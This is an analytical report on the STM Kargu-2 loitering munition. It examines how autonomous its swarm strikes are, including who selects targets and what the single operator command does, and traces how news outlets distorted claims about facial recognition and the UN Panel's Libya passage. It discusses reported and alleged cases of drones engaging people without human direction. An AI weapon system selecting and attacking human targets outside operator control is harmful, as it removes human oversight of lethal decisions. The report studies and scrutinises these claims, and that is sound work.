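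According to STM's Turkish leaflet, the swarm itself chooses a drone with suitable munitions for each target, depending on whether the target is a human or a vehicle. This requires recognising a human shape, but not a face.

Ranking targets and assigning drones to them is close to target selection as defined earlier. Whether it counts as target selection depends on who or what makes the list of targets. If an officer marks three trucks and the software decides which drone hits which truck, the officer has selected the targets, but the software has selected them if it lists every vehicle it detects in an area.

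In the English version of a May 2026 press release, STM wrote that the drones can "autonomously distinguish between personnel and vehicle targets and engage accordingly", which can be read to mean that only the sorting is autonomous. In the Turkish version, STM (2026) described the attack as autonomous too, writing that the drones can carry out *otonom angajman* (autonomous engagement) according to the type of target. Kartal's report from October has the same Turkish wording.

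### One operator and 20 drones

STM says all three attacks took place under the control of a single operator. In both language versions of the May press release, however, that phrase describes the take-off. The 20 drones "took off under the control of a single operator" and then flew to the area autonomously. In describing the attack, STM does not say what the operator did after take-off.

The "single operator command" of January is the clearest sign of a human decision before the dive. The drones had already divided themselves among the three targets when the command came, so the operator could still have held them back. Army Recognition's *STM Executes Türkiye’s First Live-Fire Drone Swarm Using 20 KARGU Loitering Munitions* also describes one command setting off all the groups at once. The operator may have looked at each target on the screen first, or may only have known that the swarm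 was in position and released it against whatever the software had found.

STM mentions no such command for the May attack, and Güleryüz spoke of "the fully autonomous destruction of targets". The Turkish text uses *tam otonom* ("fully autonomous"), so the phrase is not a translation error. The system was probably the same as four months earlier, with the same command, and he may have used the phrase loosely. Taken literally, however, it contradicts the statement, still on STM's product page in June, that the operator fully performs the strike. The two statements are consistent only if the one on the product page applies just to drones flying alone, and STM doesn't limit it in that way.

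In another kind of control, the operator approves nothing and can only intervene. The War Zone described a semi-autonomous mode of the Kargu-2 in 2020, in which the operator sends the drone to an area and it then finds and engages targets itself. While the radio link holds, the operator can redirect it or call off the attack. TurDef's *Single-drone era ends as STM tests live swarm strike* reports that the January swarm flew to the area under the "supervision" of one operator. That would fit this kind of control, though "supervision" may just be a synonym for "control" here.

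Approving each target separately would be hard with 20 drones. If the operator uses the standard 10.1-inch tablet and it shows every camera at once, each picture is about 4 cm wide. The software could instead show one picture per target, which would have meant three pictures at Polatlı and two in October. An operator could manage that as long as the targets keep still and the drones don't find new ones.

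According to Kartal, someone had detected the enemy infantry before the swarm took off in the October exercise. The operator therefore knew roughly what was in the target area, and on a firing range everything in that area is presumably meant to be hit. One command for 20 drones is a reasonable safeguard under those conditions. In a village, where people walk in and out of the search area, the same command would cover people the operator had never seen.

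## How news coverage reported the claims

Readers far outside the arms trade encountered claims that the Kargu-2 recognises faces and that it hunted people down in Libya on its own. The first claim began with İkinci's 2019 interview in Hürriyet, and the second with two paragraphs by the UN Panel. Several outlets worked from other outlets' articles instead of these sources, and such retellings introduced some of the best-known wording.

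### How facial recognition became a search for individuals

Daily Sabah ran its September 2019 article under a headline about deliveries to the army and mentioned facial recognition only in the fifth paragraph. The drone news site UAS Vision reran the text with a new headline, *Turkish Army to Get Kamikaze Drones with Facial Recognition*.

In November 2019 Biometric Update, a trade site for the biometrics industry, published *Turkey adds autonomous facial recognition kamikaze drones to military portfolio*. The article credited Daily Sabah but left out İkinci, presenting the manager's claim as fact. It also said the drones can "easily" destroy a brigade and a warship, where Daily Sabah had written that they would have the capacity to do so.

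Biometric Update also wrote that the drones "use facial recognition to detect human targets", which confuses facial recognition with person detection. The sentence ends by crediting a report by the Dutch peace organisation PAX and quoting a line about entering target coordinates. That line closely matches STM's 2018 promotional video. It isn't clear whether PAX was also the source for the claim about facial recognition.

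Forbes then covered the drone in a June 2020 article by the technology journalist David Hambling. According to Turkish Minute's summary of the article, İkinci said that the drone has facial recognition, "suggesting it can seek out specific individuals". Daily Sabah's English version of the interview does not mention seeking out individuals. The inference is reasonable if the drone has facial recognition, but it is based entirely on İkinci's remark.

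Turkish Minute's opening sentence also said that all 500 drones the army was about to receive had facial recognition, though İkinci had been talking about 30. The figure of 500 came from Anadolu's report on its visit to STM in June 2020, and that report doesn't mention faces.

The same summary describes a "standard mode", in which an operator controls the drone directly from up to six miles away. In this mode, the drone locks on to a target and dives once someone has spotted it, which is ordinary terminal guidance. But the summary also describes the drone as "highly autonomous" and able to identify targets without human help.

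Two articles from 2021 repeated the facial recognition claim but left out the human operator. Dettmer (2021), in *Possible First Use of AI-Armed Drones Triggers Alarm Bells*, a Voice of America story, wrote that STM had told Turkish media "last year" about facial recognition "allowing individual targets to be identified and neutralized". The interview was from 2019, not 2020, and the wording made Forbes's inference read like part of STM's statement. The AI newsletter The Batch, in *Deadly Drones Act Alone*, wrote without attribution that the drones have face-recognition algorithms "to find and strike targets without explicit human direction".

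### From the UN report to a "rogue" drone

Trimble reported in Aviation Week's *UN: Turkish Drones Attacked Libyan Forces In Autonomous Mode* that the UN published the Panel's report in March 2021, but the passage on the Kargu-2 went unnoticed until the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists ran an article about it in late May. The Bulletin's article, by the drone analyst Zachary Kallenborn, was headlined *Was a flying killer robot used in Libya? Quite possibly*. Kallenborn wrote that "if anyone was killed in an autonomous attack", it would probably be the first known case of its kind.

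New Scientist's headline was "Drones may have attacked humans fully autonomously for the first time". Hambling also wrote that article, so the same journalist helped spread both claims. James Vincent writes in The Verge's *Have autonomous robots started killing in war?* that New Scientist included careful caveats but "later reports lost this nuance".

The Panel wrote that drones had hunted down "logistics convoys and retreating" forces. A Business Insider headline changed the target to one person, describing "a rogue killer drone" that hunted down "a human target without being instructed to". Only the words "hunted down" in that headline come from the Panel. EurAsian Times reproduced the headline in an embedded tweet.

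The Panel wrote that someone had programmed the weapons to attack, which also contradicts the words "rogue" and "without being instructed". A drone that attacks because of its programming is following instructions, even if its operator can see or do little at that moment. The trade magazine IMPO wrote of a "rogue mission" in *Rogue Drone Hunted Human* and credited New Scientist for the story. Inverse ran a similar headline, *UN reports a killer drone hunted down humans all by itself*, but conceded later in the article that "someone had to program the drone".

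Inverse also combined two of the Panel's sentences, writing that the Kargu-2 was programmed to attack the convoys and retreating troops. This turns a description of how the drone was set up into an account of a particular attack.

In *World in shock as “killer drone” hunts and kill on its own*, published by the defence news site Military Africa, Lionel (2021) wrote that the drone "killed one of Haftar's soldiers while he tried to retreat", and described it diving at him and exploding. The Panel's passage mentions neither the soldier nor this scene. Lionel probably combined the "human target" of the headlines with a general description of how the Kargu-2 attacks.

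Some outlets changed the Panel's wording inside quotations. Slashdot's *Autonomous Drone Attacked Soldiers in Libya All on Its Own* reproduces a CNET text that quotes the Panel as saying forces were "hunted down and remotely engaged by lethal autonomous weapons systems". CNET dropped "the unmanned combat aerial vehicles or" after "by" without an ellipsis, which makes the Panel seem certain about which weapon engaged the forces. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) marked its cut, but removed "remotely", the only word in the phrase that hinted a person was involved.

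Dettmer strayed further from the UN report, writing that it described "so-called swarm attacks" and the first successful attack by AI-equipped drones. The Panel's passage doesn't mention a swarm, and STM was still developing the full swarm capability at the time. Dettmer did add an "if" before calling the attacks a new chapter in warfare.

### What the careful accounts checked

Vincent noted that the Panel's report does not say outright that autonomous robots killed anyone. He also asked two specialists, who disagreed. Kallenborn thought the report "heavily implies" that the drones used machine learning in the attack, while Jack McDonald, a lecturer in war studies at King's College London, thought the Kargu-2 could be used autonomously, "but we don't necessarily know if it was". McDonald added that long-range missiles and howitzers were also fired in the battle, so it would be hard to say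 which weapon caused which casualties.

Even Vincent made one mistake. He wrote that Haftar's forces "suffered significant casualties" as a result of the drones, but the Panel wrote that the Pantsir air-defence systems suffered them. Rešlová later reprinted long extracts from his article next to the Panel's text in *Libya, The Use of Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a teaching case for the Red Cross.

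Al-Monitor qualified its report with "if confirmed", noted that the UN had not specified any deaths, and obtained an account from Turkish military sources. Connecticut Public's *A Military Drone With A Mind Of Its Own* (2021), a story from the US broadcaster NPR, announced the weapon's "wartime debut" and immediately followed this with a caveat about deaths. bne IntelliNews' *Turkey ‘possibly behind world’s first battlefield killing by autonomous combat drone’* (2021) reported that the Panel had not established whether the drone was in autonomous or manual mode.

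Trimble checked the sourcing and reported that the claim about the Kargu-2 came from a single confidential source. However, the footnote citing that source belongs to the Panel's next sentence, about electronic jamming. The French defence site Theatrum Belli questioned how the Panel could have known that the drones were flying fully autonomously, arguing that one can hardly assert this without equipment to intercept their radio signals. This is a good objection to any claim based only on watching the attack.

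These accounts were more careful about deaths than about what the drone can do. The caption in bne IntelliNews states without qualification that "The Kargu-2 can pick out its own target". The Independent's *Military drones may have attacked humans for first time* hedged its headline but wrote that, according to STM, the drone uses object classification "to select and engage targets", which is more than STM's product texts claimed. In George Mason University's *Autonomous weapons aren’t science fiction* (2021), Kallenborn said that nobody knew whether anyone had used the weapon autonomously against people, "but we know the weapon can". He seems to have relied on STM's own description, which does not separate classifying a target from choosing it. The university's article also says the UN reported that the drone had contributed to casualties, which Kallenborn had been careful not to write.

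### Did it matter if nobody could prove it?

UNIDIR's commentator, whose piece Defense One (2021) also published, was one of the few to treat the drone's abilities as uncertain. If the drone could carry out every step of a strike and tell targets apart by details such as faces, "as the manufacturer claims", it would meet most definitions of a lethal autonomous weapon. If it only locked on to targets and tracked them, it would be closer to a heat-seeking missile. The commentator thought its actual abilities were probably somewhere in between.

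The commentary's main point was the uncertainty itself. An autonomous drone looks the same from the ground as one with an operator, and even taking the weapon apart won't always reveal what it can do, so a treaty that bans "autonomous" weapons would be hard to enforce. This argument doesn't depend on what happened in Libya. The commentator also concluded that the case proves some armies will use such weapons before they are reliable, but it proves much less if operators chose every target.

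In the Lieber Institute article, Nasu called the debate about a first death "misguided" from a humanitarian point of view. Nasu thought the important questions were whether the drone could spare wounded or surrendering soldiers, and whether commanders had restricted it to areas without civilians. An unsupervised attack could be lawful under those conditions, and supervision would not guarantee that an attack was lawful.

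Ulrike Franke of the European Council on Foreign Relations didn't see why the story was news. Franke wrote on Twitter that armies had been using loitering munitions for some time, and that the new part was a UN report calling them lethal autonomous weapons. World Politics Review's *The Campaign to Ban ‘Killer Robots’ Just Got a Boost* pointed out that the Panel had mentioned the drone to criticise Turkey for sending weapons to Libya, not to warn about autonomy.

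### How the denial travelled

Güleryüz's denial appeared on 20 June 2021, too late for the first wave of stories. Axios, Military Africa, The Verge, bne IntelliNews, NPR and Dettmer all published their articles between 29 May and 7 June. None of the articles mentions asking STM how the drone selects its targets.

EurAsian Times repeated the denial reported by Nikkei Asia and wrote that Turkey had "refuted" the reports, although Güleryüz had offered no proof. A few paragraphs later, it repeated STM's statement that the drone comes in "both autonomous and manual modes" without addressing whether this was consistent with the denial. Shephard Media's headline said STM had denied that the drone could strike autonomously, but the article said STM had been "forced to deny" autonomous attacks in Libya, which is a separate denial.

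TurDef's headline for its report on Demir's denial ended with "KARGU-2 Does not Attack Autonomously", while his concession that Turkey could field the capability appeared in the last paragraph. In another article, TurDef called the Western coverage an "anti-campaign" and complained that the Bulletin had left out the Harop, an Israeli loitering munition. A simpler explanation for the omission is that the Panel's sentence names the Kargu-2 and not the Harop.

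None of these news reports used STM's earlier marketing to challenge the denial. Bode and Watts did that two years later. A Reuters commentary in The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, treated the marketing as evidence of what the drone can do. It reported STM as saying the Kargu-2 can "select targets autonomously" in a "fire and forget" mode. The commentary doesn't mention the denial and may have come out before Güleryüz made it.

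*This military drone with AI attacks enemies without operator's command* appeared on the Indian video news site Editorji in May 2022, eleven months after the denial. Its headline continues "in high demand, says firm". The first two sentences describe a drone that attacks "without specific commands" and is in high demand, and say that STM's general manager "claimed recently" that this was so. Güleryüz had reportedly claimed that at least 20 countries wanted to buy the drone, but a reader would think he was boasting about the ability he had denied.

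Editorji's account of the attack in Libya relied on the website bulgarianmilitary.com, which Editorji said was quoting a UN document. The quotation contains the phrase "highly efficient autonomous mode". The closest phrase in the Panel's passage is "highly effective combination", which refers to two kinds of drone working together against the Pantsirs.

### The versions still online

The Signal's *Terminators* (May 2025) opened an interview about military automation by describing the Kargu-2 as "the first known case" of killer robots sent to track and kill human beings, leaving out Kallenborn's "if". It dated the operation to 27 March 2020, the day the Libyan government announced its offensive.

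In June 2026, New Scientist described a different case as the first, under the headline *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time*, according to the website of the Oxford Internet Institute, one of whose professors commented on the story. A senior figure in the Ukrainian defence industry had told the magazine about a test two years earlier in which drones were set to destroy anything in a given area.

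The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harm involving AI, now includes "Allegedly" in its title for the Libyan case. But one article filed there, *AI-powered drone deployed in Libya has possibly killed people* (2021), still says no human was operating the drone during the attack, although it quotes the Panel's sentence in full, including the "or".

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a similar monitor with summaries that it labels as AI-generated and not its official view. OECD's *AI-Powered KARGU Drones Deployed and Exported for Lethal Military Use* covers an export deal of June 2025 and describes the drone as "capable of lethal strikes without direct human control". The software classed six of the eleven Turkish news items filed under it as incidents, meaning that the drone had caused harm, and five only as hazards, though all eleven were about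 the same sale.

STM's press release on that sale has a section headed "Man-in-the-Loop Principle", and its release on the previous sale says the drone operates "completely under the control of the operator". The OECD's summary contains neither phrase, though the Turkish articles may have already left them out. In January 2026, another OECD entry, *Export of Turkish AI-Enabled Armed Drones to NATO/EU Country Raises Risk Concerns* (2026), described both the Kargu-2 and STM's fixed-wing munition Alpagu as having "autonomous targeting and lethal capabilities".
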